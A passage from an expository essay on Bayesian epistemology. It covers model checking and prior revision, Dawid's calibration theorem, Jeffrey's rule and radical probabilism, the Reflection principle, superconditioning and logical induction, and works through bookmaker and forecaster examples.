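Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The researchers began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs showed that the model fitted badly, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated a posterior probability for either model. After the 2008 election, they found the second model inadequate too and expanded it again.

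Gelman and Shalizi argue that conditionalization could not have done this, because it only redistributes credence among the possibilities in the prior. When all of those are false, the posterior usually concentrates on whichever come closest to predicting the data, and it may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent divides her credence equally between two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 3/4 and that it is 1/4. If heads leads tails by d tosses, her odds on 3/4 against 1/4 are 3^d to 1, so a lead of ten gives odds of 59,049 to 1. In an endless series of tosses, heads and tails will each lead by ten again and again, so she will keep switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

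She could reserve some credence for "none of the above". But to conditionalize, she would need to know how probable the data are if none of her hypotheses is true, and "none of the above" is too vague to determine that. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if she could calculate this probability, including it might change her conclusions substantially.

### Whether revision is conditionalization after all

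A defender of the fixed belief function can reply that the statistician's written model was only part of her opinion. Suppose the bookmaker had always had a 1% credence in a timing error that would raise the variance of a single result from 1 to 100. A gain of 6 seconds is about 950 times as probable with the error as without it. Conditionalizing on that gain raises her credence in an error from 1% to 91% and lowers her estimate of μ from 3 seconds to about 0.3, so she doesn't need to revise her belief function.

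She might instead have given that 1% to the possibility that the horse is exceptional on wet ground, with a variance of 100 for μ itself. This hypothesis makes a gain of 6 seconds exactly as probable as the timing error does, so her credence in it also rises to 91%, but her estimate becomes about 5.7 seconds. She cannot choose between these wider models on the basis of the failed check. If she had one of them in mind all along, she has conditionalized, but if she had no opinion about timing errors or exceptional horses until she saw the result, she is forming a new opinion now.

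Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, defends a version of the wider-model reply. Some cognitive scientists think that perception is Bayesian inference over a vast stock of possible patterns. If so, a statistician who notices a curve in a graph may be conditionalizing on a "mental prior" that she never wrote down. Kruschke does not insist that people work this way, and even if they do, the fixed-function view also requires the mental prior to have stayed the same. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a middle position. They keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method of inference, but expect its users to check their models and judge whether the results support conclusions about the real world.

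Another reply is that the statistician reported her prior wrongly. This is often plausible, since people choose priors partly for mathematical convenience. Senn's *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* (2011) makes this reply harder to use. A statistician normally asks a client for a prior and calculates the posterior, but she could instead show the client the data, ask for a posterior, and calculate the prior. Senn calls this "downdating" and sees no mathematical reason to prefer the usual direction.

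Suppose the bookmaker sees the 6-second gain and says that her opinion of μ now has mean 5 and variance 0.5. We can calculate backwards that her prior must have had mean 4 and variance 1. Under that prior, a $1 ticket on μ being above 3 was worth 84 cents before the run. Under the prior she stated, it was worth about a seventh of a cent. If she was selling such tickets at the lower price that morning, it is hard to believe that she had merely misreported her opinion.

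The result might also puzzle her so much that her new opinion has a variance of 4. No prior could have led to that opinion, because one measurement with a variance of 1 cannot produce a normal posterior with a variance greater than 1. She must have changed her mind about the measurement as well.

Senn argues that, under de Finetti's theory, if any possible result would make you want to change your prior, then the prior was wrong, even for results that would have left you content with it. Senn concludes that someone who follows the theory is not allowed to check models or go "back to the drawing board". Senn uses this to criticize the claim that the theory is the only correct system of inference, but accepts the theory as one practical tool among others.

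Mayo reports in *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?* that the statistician I. J. Good suggested meeting this standard by imagining every possible result in advance and choosing a prior one could accept in each case. This is Savage's "Look before you leap" applied to priors, and it has the same drawback, that nobody could finish the task. Good allowed that a person might change a prior after seeing the results.

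### Using the data twice

An agent who revises her prior after seeing the data risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the bookmaker sees the 6-second gain, decides that her prior should have been centred on 6 with variance 1, and then conditionalizes on that gain. Her posterior has mean 6 and variance 0.5. She would have got the same posterior with no prior information from two independent runs that each showed a 6-second gain, but she has timed only one. The statistician David Cox, whom Mayo quotes, saw nothing inherently inconsistent in changing a prior because of the data, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible after seeing them.

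Posterior predictive checks also use the data twice, which makes them more lenient than prior predictive checks. After the bookmaker has conditionalized on the 6-second gain, her distribution for another run has mean 3 and variance 1.5. A gain of 6 is about 2.4 standard deviations from that mean, and the two-sided probability is 1.4%, compared with 0.002% in the prior check. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too weak to be useful.

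Someone who chooses a check after looking at the data can also get almost any verdict she wants. Kruschke showed this with 50 simulated data points scattered around a curve, with a few outliers. A check for curvature gave a probability of 0.116, too high to reject a straight line by the usual standard, although fitting a model that allowed for a curve clearly revealed one. Kruschke then fitted the type of model that had generated the data, looked for an odd pattern in the points, and devised a measure of it. The probability was now 0.032, low enough to reject a correct model. Kruschke concludes that an analyst who suspects a pattern should add it to the model and estimate its size.

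In a comment on Mayo's article, Senn points out a problem that arises even when a model passes its check. An analyst who would have dropped the model if it had failed usually reports the same posterior as someone who would have kept it regardless. Her conclusion is too strong, because she was less committed to the model than that person was.

New data provide some protection. Box expected investigators to use each round of criticism to design the next experiment, and a revised model has to predict results that were not used to revise it.

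### What the practice shows

Guides to Bayesian practice recommend revision as a routine step. *Principled Bayesian Workflow* advises analysts to start with a first model, compare its consequences with expert knowledge they had not yet considered, and improve the model if the consequences are surprising. Such revision is unavoidable, according to the guide, because nobody can state all of their expertise precisely. Bickel (2021), in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Defended and Calibrated by Bayesian Model Checking*, argues that a conflict between data and model may indicate that the model needs revision. Gelman (2024), in a blog post comparing model checking to scientific self-correction, counts it as an advantage that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers, because they alert the analyst to a faulty model.

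This practice shows what people find useful, but it does not settle what rationality requires. A method may suit people with little time and incomplete models, yet be useless to an agent who has considered every possibility. Gelman and Shalizi also point out that most statisticians do not believe their models, and they treat a prior as a device for stabilizing estimates, so it need not represent anyone's degrees of belief. A statistician who replaces such a prior has not necessarily changed any of her credences, which limits what one can infer from their examples.

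If the prior does represent the bookmaker's credences, a fixed routine for replacing it exposes her to Lewis's bets. Suppose she announces that whenever a result is more than three standard deviations from its expected value, she will post a price 20 cents below the price conditionalizing would give. She gives such results a probability of 0.0027, so by the formula for Lewis's bets her sure loss on a $1 ticket is $0.20 × 0.0027, or about a twentieth of a cent. The loss is small because she plans to depart from her conditional credences only in cases she thinks are very unlikely. But an opponent can raise the stakes, and Lewis's complaint that she puts two values on one transaction applies whatever the amount.

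### A forecaster who cannot doubt herself

A long record of bad forecasts looks like a good reason to distrust one's belief function. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent agent with a fixed belief function must be certain that she will never have such a record in the long run.

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% probability of rain, and similarly for other figures. Suppose she forecasts each day's weather the day before by conditionalizing on everything she has seen. Someone then selects test days by any rule that uses only information available when she makes each forecast. Among the test days up to day k, let p_k be the proportion on which it rains and π_k her average forecast. Dawid's theorem states that, with probability 1 by her own belief function, if the test days never run out, then

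p_k − π_k → 0.

According to the forecaster's own credences, the expected difference between each outcome and her forecast is zero, whatever has happened before. She therefore expects her errors to cancel out in the long run.

Suppose that every day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded her figure 80 times. Her initial credence that this would happen at least 80 times was about 6 in 10 billion. Her credence that the maximum will exceed her next figure is still 1/2, because she takes the whole record into account and chooses the figure to make it so. It would seem sensible for her to decide that her figures are too low and raise that credence to about 80%, but Dawid concludes that a forecaster who wants to recalibrate forecasts of this kind is incoherent.

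Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, and an agent with the uniform exchangeable prior forecasts each toss. Her forecasts are close to 1/2 and half the tosses land heads, so she seems well calibrated. But among the tosses that follow a head, her forecasts are still close to 1/2 and none lands heads. By Dawid's theorem, she was certain beforehand that no such failure of calibration would persist, so she had ruled out this pattern before the first toss.

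Dawid regarded this as a paradox for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of her own calibration. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior is well calibrated whatever happens, so she cannot justify her certainty by finding one. As in Putnam's diagonal argument, the weather could be dry whenever her forecast of rain is above 1/2 and wet otherwise. Her forecasts must then be badly wrong on at least one of these two groups of days.

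Some subjectivists attach less importance to calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. But de Finetti, in a 1962 remark that Dawid (2018) quotes in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, readily admitted that comparing his probabilities with actual events might influence his further judgement. If his belief function is fixed, though, it already determines that influence. A bad record can then change his forecasts but can't lead him to conclude that the function itself is a poor guide.

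### Belot's charge of immodesty

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) bases a general objection on this kind of certainty ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Other theorems imply that a Bayesian agent is certain her credences will converge to the truth about many questions as evidence accumulates. Belot argues that these theorems are a liability because they imply that a rational agent must have a sort of arrogance.

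In one of Belot's examples, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. She wants to know whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, which means that it eventually repeats the same block forever. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would raise her credence that the number is rational above 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. An adversary can then show her a repeating block until her credence is high, break the pattern until it is low, and keep alternating so that her credence never converges. Belot shows that for every Bayesian agent there is a rich infinite family of sequences that would prevent her from reaching the truth, yet she must be certain that she will not meet any of them.

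The convergence theorems depend on countable additivity, which extends the addition law to infinitely many mutually exclusive propositions. An agent who requires only finite additivity, as de Finetti did, can coherently be less than certain that she will converge. A subjectivist can take this position without revising her belief function, but she has to give up an axiom that most mathematicians use.

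One can also question Belot's measure of how common the failures are, which is topological. By that measure, the frequency of heads never settles down in a typical sequence of coin tosses. An agent who matched her credences to it would hardly be modest, since she would have to be extremely confident that observed frequencies will keep fluctuating forever.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, answers that most of Belot's worries disappear if one considers large but finite numbers of observations. No agent ever sees an infinite sequence, and a coherent agent can doubt that she will be close to the truth after any particular number of observations. The forecaster with the temperatures, for example, assigns a probability of about 6% to being at least ten percentage points off after 100 days, and practically zero to being that far off after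 10,000 days. But this is doubt about her luck, since she calculates these probabilities with the same belief function whose reliability is in question.

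## Changes of odds with no proposition learned: Jeffrey's radical probabilism

So far the bookmaker has always learned something she could put into words, such as that the track is wet. Richard Jeffrey thought that experience often changes our credences without teaching us any proposition we can state. If he was right, an agent could have a conditional credence for every proposition she can state and still have no rule for updating on many of her experiences.

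Clarence Irving Lewis had taken the opposite view in his dictum "No probability without certainty". Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, traces the dictum to the idea that people must update by conditioning on their evidence. Jeffrey objected that our senses do not give us sentences to condition on. One of his examples comes from Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982). A listener about to hear a recording of Shakespeare knows only that the reader is Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and her credence in each is about 0.5. As soon as she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9.

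Something definite in the sound caused the change, but she can't say what it was. If someone wrote out a very long description of the sound, she would not recognise it as what she had heard. She can state some things she is now certain of, such as that the reader is a man with a trained voice, but they leave out most of what caused the change. Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in this, since we recognise friends' faces and the taste of familiar food in the same way.

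David Lewis denied that he and Jeffrey disagreed, since his own advice was for an ideal subject and Jeffrey's was for fallible people. Lewis's reply keeps conditionalization as an ideal, but the ideal agent must consider more possibilities at the start, because she now needs a proposition, and a credence in it, for every slight difference in sound.

### Jeffrey's rule

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey gave a rule for such cases. Suppose an experience directly changes an agent's credences in some propositions E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true. For any proposition A, the rule is

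new P(A) = old P(A|E₁) × new P(E₁) + … + old P(A|Eₙ) × new P(Eₙ).

Say the bookmaker glimpses the track at dusk through a steamed-up window. She is not certain of anything that would settle the matter, but her credence in a wet track rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Her credence in a win is 0.60 given a wet track and 0.30 given a dry one, so

new P(H) = 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.54.

If the glimpse had made her certain of a wet track, the same formula would have given her a credence of 0.60 in a win, so conditionalization is a special case of Jeffrey's rule. But Jeffrey's rule also lets her undo a change in credence. If she looks again and decides the shine was only lamplight, and her credence in a wet track returns to 0.50, her credence in a win returns to 0.45.

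The rule takes the 0.80 as given and leaves open whether the glimpse justified it. The figure also depends on her starting credence of 0.50. The glimpse moved her odds on a wet track from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. A colleague who began at 0.20 and gave the glimpse the same weight would move from 1:4 to 1:1, or a credence of 0.50. If he copied her 0.80, he would be adopting her earlier opinion of the weather along with the evidence.

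### The rule still assumes rigidity

Jeffrey proved that his formula holds exactly when credences conditional on each Eᵢ stay the same. In the Shakespeare case this is plausible. Suppose the listener thinks it 90% likely that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier, and 10% likely if he is Gielgud. Nothing in the voice bears on those figures, so her credence that the reader loved Leigh falls from 0.50 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. But if the bookmaker's window had also given her a blurred view of the horse, her opinion of its chances on a wet track might have changed too, and 0.54 would be the wrong answer. (Rigidity can also fail when someone learns a plain proposition.)

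She could try to keep using the rule by dividing the possibilities more finely. If she treats the four cells of her table as the Eᵢ, rigidity always holds, because each cell settles whether the horse wins. But then she must choose all four new numbers directly, so the rule doesn't determine any of them. Jeffrey called this starting over from scratch.

Between these extremes, the rule can describe a change that de Finetti's account excluded. Diaconis and Zabell consider three trials whose results an agent judges exchangeable both before and after she changes her mind. At both times, she must then give equal credence to sequences with the same number of successes, so rigidity holds for the four possible totals, and she only has to reassess those. Suppose she began with the uniform F, which gives each total 1/4, and now suspects that the trials all come out the same way. She gives 0.4 to no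 successes, 0.4 to three, and 0.1 to each of the other totals. Her credence that the third trial will succeed given that the first two do rises from 3/4 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1/3), or 12/13. She has replaced her F with another, which changes this predictive credence but leaves every credence conditional on a total unchanged.

Diaconis and Zabell, among others, also showed that Jeffrey's rule makes the smallest change, in various senses, that satisfies its conditions. Jeffrey welcomed the result but denied that it justified the rule. He thought it showed only that we have adequate measures of how close two belief functions are.

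Skyrms offers a betting argument for the rule, on the assumption that the glimpse tells the bookmaker about the weather and nothing else. Suppose she will inspect the track properly before the race, and will then post 60 cents on the horse if the track is wet and 30 cents if it is dry. If she posts 60 cents straight after the glimpse instead of 54, an opponent can sell her a ticket on the horse for 60 cents and buy from her, for 24 cents, a ticket that pays 30 cents if the track is wet. After the inspection he buys the horse ticket back at her new price. If the track is wet, he pays her 60 cents for it and collects 30 on the other ticket. If it is dry, he pays her 30 and collects nothing. She loses 6 cents either way. Skyrms says that there is no such argument without the assumption about the glimpse, and that the argument for ordinary conditionalization needs the same kind of assumption.

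### Reflection

Jeffrey's later position, radical probabilism, holds that conditionalization and his own rule are right when their conditions are met and unjustified otherwise. An agent may therefore move from one belief function to another by a process nobody can describe. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) uses Skyrms's term "black box" for such learning and asks why we should regard the change as a response to new information rather than as arbitrary.

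Suppose the bookmaker, whose credence is still 0.45, is about to walk to the paddock and look at the horse. She knows from long experience that her credence afterward will be either 0.70 or 0.20, and she thinks the two equally likely. She cannot name any evidence that would lead her to either. Her present credence is still the average of the two, since 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45.

In van Fraassen's form of the Reflection principle, an agent's credence in H, given that her later credence in H will be r, should be r. It follows that her current credence in H should equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how probable she now considers each one. The statistician Michael Goldstein published a version of the principle in 1983, and van Fraassen named it in "Belief and the Will" in 1984, as part of the case for his voluntarism.

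The Dutch book uses two tickets. The first pays $1 if she later posts 70 cents on the horse. The second pays $1 if she posts 70 cents and the horse also wins. If she posts 70 cents, the first ticket will be worth $1 and the second will be worth 70 cents by her new price. If she doesn't, both will be worthless. The second will therefore be worth 70% of the first in either case, so its price now must be 70% of the first's. Since the first costs 50 cents, the second should cost 35.

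If she violates Reflection and sells the second for 30 cents, an opponent can buy it and sell her seven tenths of the first for 35 cents. That puts him 5 cents ahead, and his positions cancel later whichever price she posts. He doesn't need to know what she will see in the paddock, or whether any proposition describes it.

Skyrms compares this with trading in fruit. Suppose an orange will cost $1 tomorrow and an apple either $1 or $2, while today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. A trader promises to deliver an orange tomorrow, takes the $3, buys two apples and keeps a dollar. Tomorrow she can sell even one apple for enough to buy the orange. She is sure to profit because today's prices lie outside the range spanned by tomorrow's possible prices. Skyrms derives the ordinary laws of probability in the same way. If everyone will learn tomorrow which propositions are true, each ticket will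 then be worth $0 or $1. When two propositions exclude each other, a ticket on "one or the other" will be worth the sum of the two separate tickets in every case, so the same holds for any average of those values.

Jeffrey's rule does not by itself guarantee coherence of this kind. If the bookmaker knows that her credence in a wet track will rise from 0.50 to either 0.60 or 0.80, an opponent can buy a wet-track ticket from her for 50 cents now and sell it back to her later for at least 60 cents, even if she follows the rule in either case.

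### Credences that must settle down

If Reflection always holds from one day to the next, the agent's credences form a martingale, a series whose expected next value equals its present value. As Skyrms notes, an agent who accepts countable additivity must then be certain that her credence in any proposition will approach a limit. In *It All Adds Up* (2002), Zabell recovered a version of this result for agents who, in the spirit of de Finetti, allow only finitely many bets at each time. His version needs an assumption weaker than countable additivity but stronger than the ordinary addition law.

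A simple trading strategy shows why. An opponent buys a $1 ticket whenever the price is 40 cents or less and sells it when the price reaches 60. He earns at least 20 cents on each completed round, and he can lose at most 40 cents, on a last ticket whose price never reaches 60. All these trades are fair by the agent's own credences, so by those credences his expected profit is zero. She must therefore expect at most two completed rounds on average, however long the trading goes on.

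Radical probabilists thus keep a substantial constraint even without a rule for updating. But the guarantee of convergence holds only from the agent's own point of view, like a coherent forecaster's certainty that she will be well calibrated. Gelman and Shalizi's agent, who tosses a fair coin but considers only two biased ones, also begins certain that her credences will settle, but they never do. Even credences that do converge may converge on something false.

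### Spaghetti, drink and drugs

Reflection looks much less attractive when a person expects her credence to change for a bad reason, such as forgetting. In William Talbott's 1991 example, a person is eating spaghetti for dinner. She expects to forget the meal but to remember that she has spaghetti for about one dinner in ten, so her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 0.10. Reflection requires her to lower her credence to 0.10 now, while she is still eating. If she doesn't, an opponent can sell her a ticket tonight for 99 cents that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti, then buy it back for 10 cents once she has forgotten. Nobody would conclude from this loss that she ought to doubt what she is eating.

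Maher's drinker, who expects ten drinks to convince her that she can drive safely, is in a similar position. So is the person in Christensen's example who is about to take LSQ, a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. In the spaghetti case, though, the agent never does anything foolish. At the later date she responds sensibly to what she then remembers.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) restricts Reflection to an agent who is certain that she will conditionalize and that what she takes as evidence will be true. Given some idealizing assumptions, such as that she knows her own present credences, this restricted principle follows from the laws of probability. It does not apply to the diner who expects to forget, because she is not certain that she will conditionalize.

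Few people are certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a formula for everyone else:

P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r − D.

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence her evidence will support. In a case adapted from Maher, a magician called Persi will report the result of a fair coin toss. The agent is 90% sure he knows the result, and thinks he will otherwise guess, but he is so persuasive that she will believe him completely. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so the report supports a credence of 0.95. She expects her credence to be 1, so D is 0.05. Her credence in heads, given that she will later be certain of it, should therefore be 0.95.

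The formula, like Bayes's theorem, follows from the laws of probability, so it can't determine which of her future opinions an agent should trust. Once she has decided that, she can use it to work out the consequences.

Suppose a scientist at a small university thinks she has strong evidence for a momentous hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks that if the scientist expects to conditionalize on true and unmisleading evidence, she must lower her credence now rather than wait for contrary evidence.

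Briggs argues that the Dutch book against an agent who violates Reflection exposes self-doubt, not incoherence. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation must be wrong about something, but someone who only suspects that she does may be correct. The bets against the agent concern her own future credences, and she would not lose them in every situation we can suppose, because in some she would have stayed rational. Lewis's bets against the bookmaker who plans to post 40 cents concern the weather, and the bookmaker loses whether the track is wet or dry. Briggs therefore rejects Reflection as a general norm and keeps conditionalization.

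*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that someone who violates Reflection does not face a sure loss, and seems to only because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of gambling situations. Maher thinks that violating Reflection is permissible but that deliberately bringing about a change that violates it can be irrational. For example, a person may reasonably expect that ten drinks would distort her judgement, and still be foolish to have them. Van Fraassen (1995) generalized the principle and defended it without Dutch books, in reply to critics who compared violators of Reflection to Ulysses awaiting the Sirens. Spohn (2023) proposes adding a backward-looking principle to cover forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

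Briggs's qualification does not fit the agents radical probabilism was meant for. The bookmaker on her way to the paddock can't be certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, because she has no evidence propositions to conditionalize on. Briggs's case of a student at "William James University" raises a related problem. The student expects her teachers to change her standards of evidence, so that she becomes a theist. Briggs can say that the student should defer to her later self if the university will make her sensitive to new evidence, but not if it will impair her judgement. But Briggs admits that the account does not cover an education that gives the student good reason to question conditionalization itself.

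Huttegger uses a broader test for when to trust an expected change. The agent should expect it to make her credences more accurate and her decisions better, and it should leave her coherent over time. Each of these conditions leads to Reflection. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* extends the arguments based on coherence and better decisions to a more general mathematical setting. The bookmaker can apply these conditions without naming her evidence. She trusts her opinions after visiting the paddock but not after visiting the bar, because only the opinions from the paddock have served her well.

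### Whether the change was conditionalization after all

A defender of the fixed belief function may suspect that the bookmaker did conditionalize in the paddock, on something she couldn't put into words. Diaconis and Zabell found out exactly when one can describe a change in this way. Let P and Q be the old and new belief functions. There is a larger set of possibilities, with an added proposition N, in which conditioning P on N yields Q, if and only if there is some number B such that

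Q(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every possibility w.

The condition is necessary because P(w) can't be less than the credence in w and N together, which is P(N) × Q(w). So Q(w) is at most P(w)/P(N), and B can be 1/P(N). The condition is sufficient because one can invent an N whose credence given each w is Q(w)/(B × P(w)). Philosophers call this construction superconditioning.

It works even for the bookmaker who sees that the track is wet and posts 70 cents on the horse, although her old odds required 60. The largest ratio of new credence to old is 0.70/0.30, so B is 7/3.

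| | Old credence | Credence in N given this case | Credence in this case and N | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, horse wins | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| Wet, horse loses | 0.20 | 0.643 | 0.129 | 0.30 |
| Dry, horse wins | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, horse loses | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.429 | 1.00 |

Dividing each entry in the fourth column by the column's total gives the new credences. N might be the proposition "the track is wet and has a certain look about it", or it might not be any particular proposition.

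When there are finitely many possibilities, the theorem excludes only changes that raise a credence from zero. With infinitely many, it also excludes changes in which the ratio of new credence to old has no upper limit. The horse's 6-second gain puzzled the bookmaker so much that her opinion of its average gain went from a bell curve with variance 1 to one with variance 4. The ratio grew without limit towards the extremes, so she could not have made this change by learning any proposition to which she gave positive credence.

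Huttegger extends the theorem from a single change to the whole set of belief functions an agent might adopt next. One can represent these functions as the results of conditioning on mutually exclusive and exhaustive propositions if and only if the old belief function is a weighted average of the new ones. The weights are then the credences in the added propositions. This condition is Reflection without the requirement that the agent have opinions about her own future credences.

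The extended test is much harder to pass. If the bookmaker at 0.45 could only move to 0.50 or 0.70, each move on its own would count as superconditioning, but the pair would not, since no weighted average of 0.50 and 0.70 is 0.45. The bookmaker who announces that she will post 40 cents on a wet track and 30 on a dry one also fails. The belief function she adopts on a wet track would need a weight of 0.75 to match her old credence of 0.30 in a win on a wet track, but a weight of 1/3 to match her old credence of 0.20 in a loss on a wet track.

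Huttegger concludes that a change that fails the test can't be a response to evidence, but that passing the test doesn't prove that the agent has learned anything. The added propositions may be mere mathematical artefacts. In one of his examples, an agent will adopt one of two belief functions, each of which gives credence 0.9 to her having adopted the other. Whichever she adopts, she will be badly wrong about which one it is. The representation still exists, because a suitable prior is an average of the two functions.

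He also thinks the theorem weakens Lewis's contrast between ideal and ordinary agents, because an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule and satisfies the condition has an ideal counterpart who conditionalizes. Skyrms had earlier imagined an automaton whose credences shift mysteriously at the level its engineer can read, but which conditionalizes in its machine language. Something similar may be true of people, and the theorem specifies when this is possible.

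But a possible counterpart is not a description of the agent. Nobody could have bought a ticket on N from the bookmaker that morning, and we chose the credence of 0.643 after the event because it gives the right answer. If she really had such credences below the level of awareness, she conditionalized, but the construction doesn't show that she had them, just as Senn's backward calculation of a prior doesn't show that the statistician once held it. Someone who counts every change that passes the single-step test as conditionalization can keep the rule, but the rule then permits 70 cents, 40 cents or almost any other price on a wet track.

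### Logical induction

An agent may also change her credences just by thinking. Before anyone has calculated a distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to have a credence of 1/10 that it is 7. But mathematics determines whether it is 7, and the laws of probability, as usually applied, require a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth. So someone who learns the digit by calculating it can't have conditionalized a coherent prior, because a coherent prior would already have given the correct digit a credence of 1.

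In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method that assigns credences to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats credences as prices in a market. Each day a separate process supplies some newly proved statements, and imaginary traders buy and sell tickets on statements not yet settled. Each trader is a computer program that must choose its trades within a time limit, set at a fixed power of the number of days so far. The prices meet the standard for logical induction if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

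The method works roughly as follows.

1. List all the efficient traders, and each day bring a few more into the market.
2. Give each trader a budget, so that it must stop before its losses exceed a set amount.
3. Combine their orders, giving traders further down the list less weight.
4. Search for prices at which the combined orders would make almost no profit, however the unsettled statements turn out. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary smoothly with the prices.

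A program can do all this, though far too slowly for practical use. The prices may break the laws of probability on any given day, but they obey them in the limit. Each price also converges, because a simple trader could profit without limit from one that never stopped swinging. If no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price for each possible value of a digit will approach 10 cents before anyone has calculated that digit.

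An opponent in the earlier Dutch books had to be sure of a profit before placing his bets, but a trader's profit needn't be certain in advance. The prices fail the standard if a trader's winnings turn out to grow without limit. This standard suits an agent who may be surprised by the results of her own calculations, since even her future credences may follow from facts she already has. It is also lenient, because an agent can meet it and still lose a great deal of money at first.

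Abram Demski, who researches the theory of artificial agents, argued in 2020 that logical induction makes Jeffrey's radical probabilism precise. He imagines a defender of conditionalization objecting that nobody would design an artificial agent with uncertain observations, since the agent can at least be certain of the signal its camera delivered. He answers on Jeffrey's behalf that an agent which also learns by thinking has no clean boundary between observations and other propositions, and that a teacher might want to give it uncertain evidence on an abstract question.

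Demski also responds to the spaghetti and drink examples. On his account, a radical probabilist trusts only what she would believe at the end of a process of thought she regards as sound, not whatever she happens to believe next. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to trust the later prices its mathematical procedure would produce, but need not trust the figures a damaged computer would print. Demski concedes that this restriction is an interpretation and does not follow from Jeffrey's axioms.

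Logical induction gives an example of an agent that changes its credences without conditionalizing and that no efficient trader can exploit for ever. Its program still fixes in advance the credences it will have each day, given any possible record of proofs and observations. As with the computable revisions in Putnam's argument, an agent who started with a suitable belief function and only conditionalized would make the same forecasts of the next observation. But no such agent could match the logical inductor's credences about mathematics, because a belief function that obeyed the laws of probability would have to be certain of the answers on the first day.

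## Changing one's view of what the evidence shows, since 1990

An agent may also learn something she can state exactly, and decide on reflection that it supports a different conclusion from the one she expected. Conditionalization forbids this, because P(H|E) settled how E would bear on H before she learned E. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1990), in *Against conditionalization*, argued that it is wrong to settle the import of evidence once and for all. They objected that a sensible agent can refuse the opponent's bets, and used examples to argue that she sometimes has good reason to depart from P(H|E).

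### Teller's principle

The examples bear on an argument for conditionalization that involves no bets. Teller gave this argument in his 1973 paper, alongside Lewis's Dutch book, and based it on a qualitative principle. If two propositions each entail E and an agent finds them equally credible, she should still find them so after learning E and nothing else. E is true whichever proposition holds, so learning it seems to give her no reason to favour either.

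Teller's principle implies the whole rule of conditionalization if there are enough propositions to compare. The bookmaker has a credence of 0.30 in a wet track and a win, and 0.20 in a wet track and a loss. She can divide this total of 0.50 into five equal parts of 0.10 by imagining a three-way spinner for the wins and a coin for the losses. When she learns that the track is wet, Teller's principle requires the five parts to remain equal, and they must now sum to 1, so each rises to 0.20. Three of them are wins, so her new credence in a win is 0.60, which equals the old P(H|E). Anyone who thinks she may post another price must therefore reject Teller's principle or deny that she can divide her credence this way.

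### Peterson's nationality

In one example, an agent knows that Peterson is either Swedish or Norwegian, and her credence is 0.2 that he is Swedish and 0.8 that he is Norwegian. She then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, and conditionalizing gives her 0.5 for each nationality. For her odds to move from 1:4 to 1:1, she must have thought this statistic four times as likely if Peterson is Swedish as if he is Norwegian. So before learning it, she gave equal credence to "Peterson is Swedish and 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes" and "Peterson is Norwegian and 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes". By Teller's principle, these credences must stay equal after she learns the statistic.

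Bacchus and colleagues instead defend 0.8 for Swedish and 0.2 for Norwegian, which fits Kyburg's theory that credences derive from known frequencies. How convincing this is depends on where the agent got her original credence of 0.2 that Peterson is Swedish. If she had heard him speak and thought his accent was Norwegian, the statistic does not cancel that evidence, and 0.5 looks like a fair compromise. If she only had a hunch that most Scandinavians are Norwegian, she now knows the hunch was wrong, and it is odd to let it keep lowering her credence.

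A Bayesian can reach 0.8 without breaking any rule. The agent's earlier credence that Peterson is Swedish, given that 80% of Scandinavians are, should have been 0.8. With prior odds of 1:4, she should therefore have thought the statistic sixteen times as likely if he is Swedish as if he is not. But her conditional credence was 0.5. Even if she now sees that this was a poor judgement, conditionalization requires her to adopt 0.5 as her new credence when she learns the statistic.

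She might say that the 0.5 misdescribed her real opinion, which is believable if she had never bet on it.

### The race that was not a tie

In another example, an agent expects a race to end in a tie, but learns that there was a winner. When she thinks about why she was wrong, she decides that motivation matters more than she had supposed, so she thinks the runner who was keener to win is more likely to have won.

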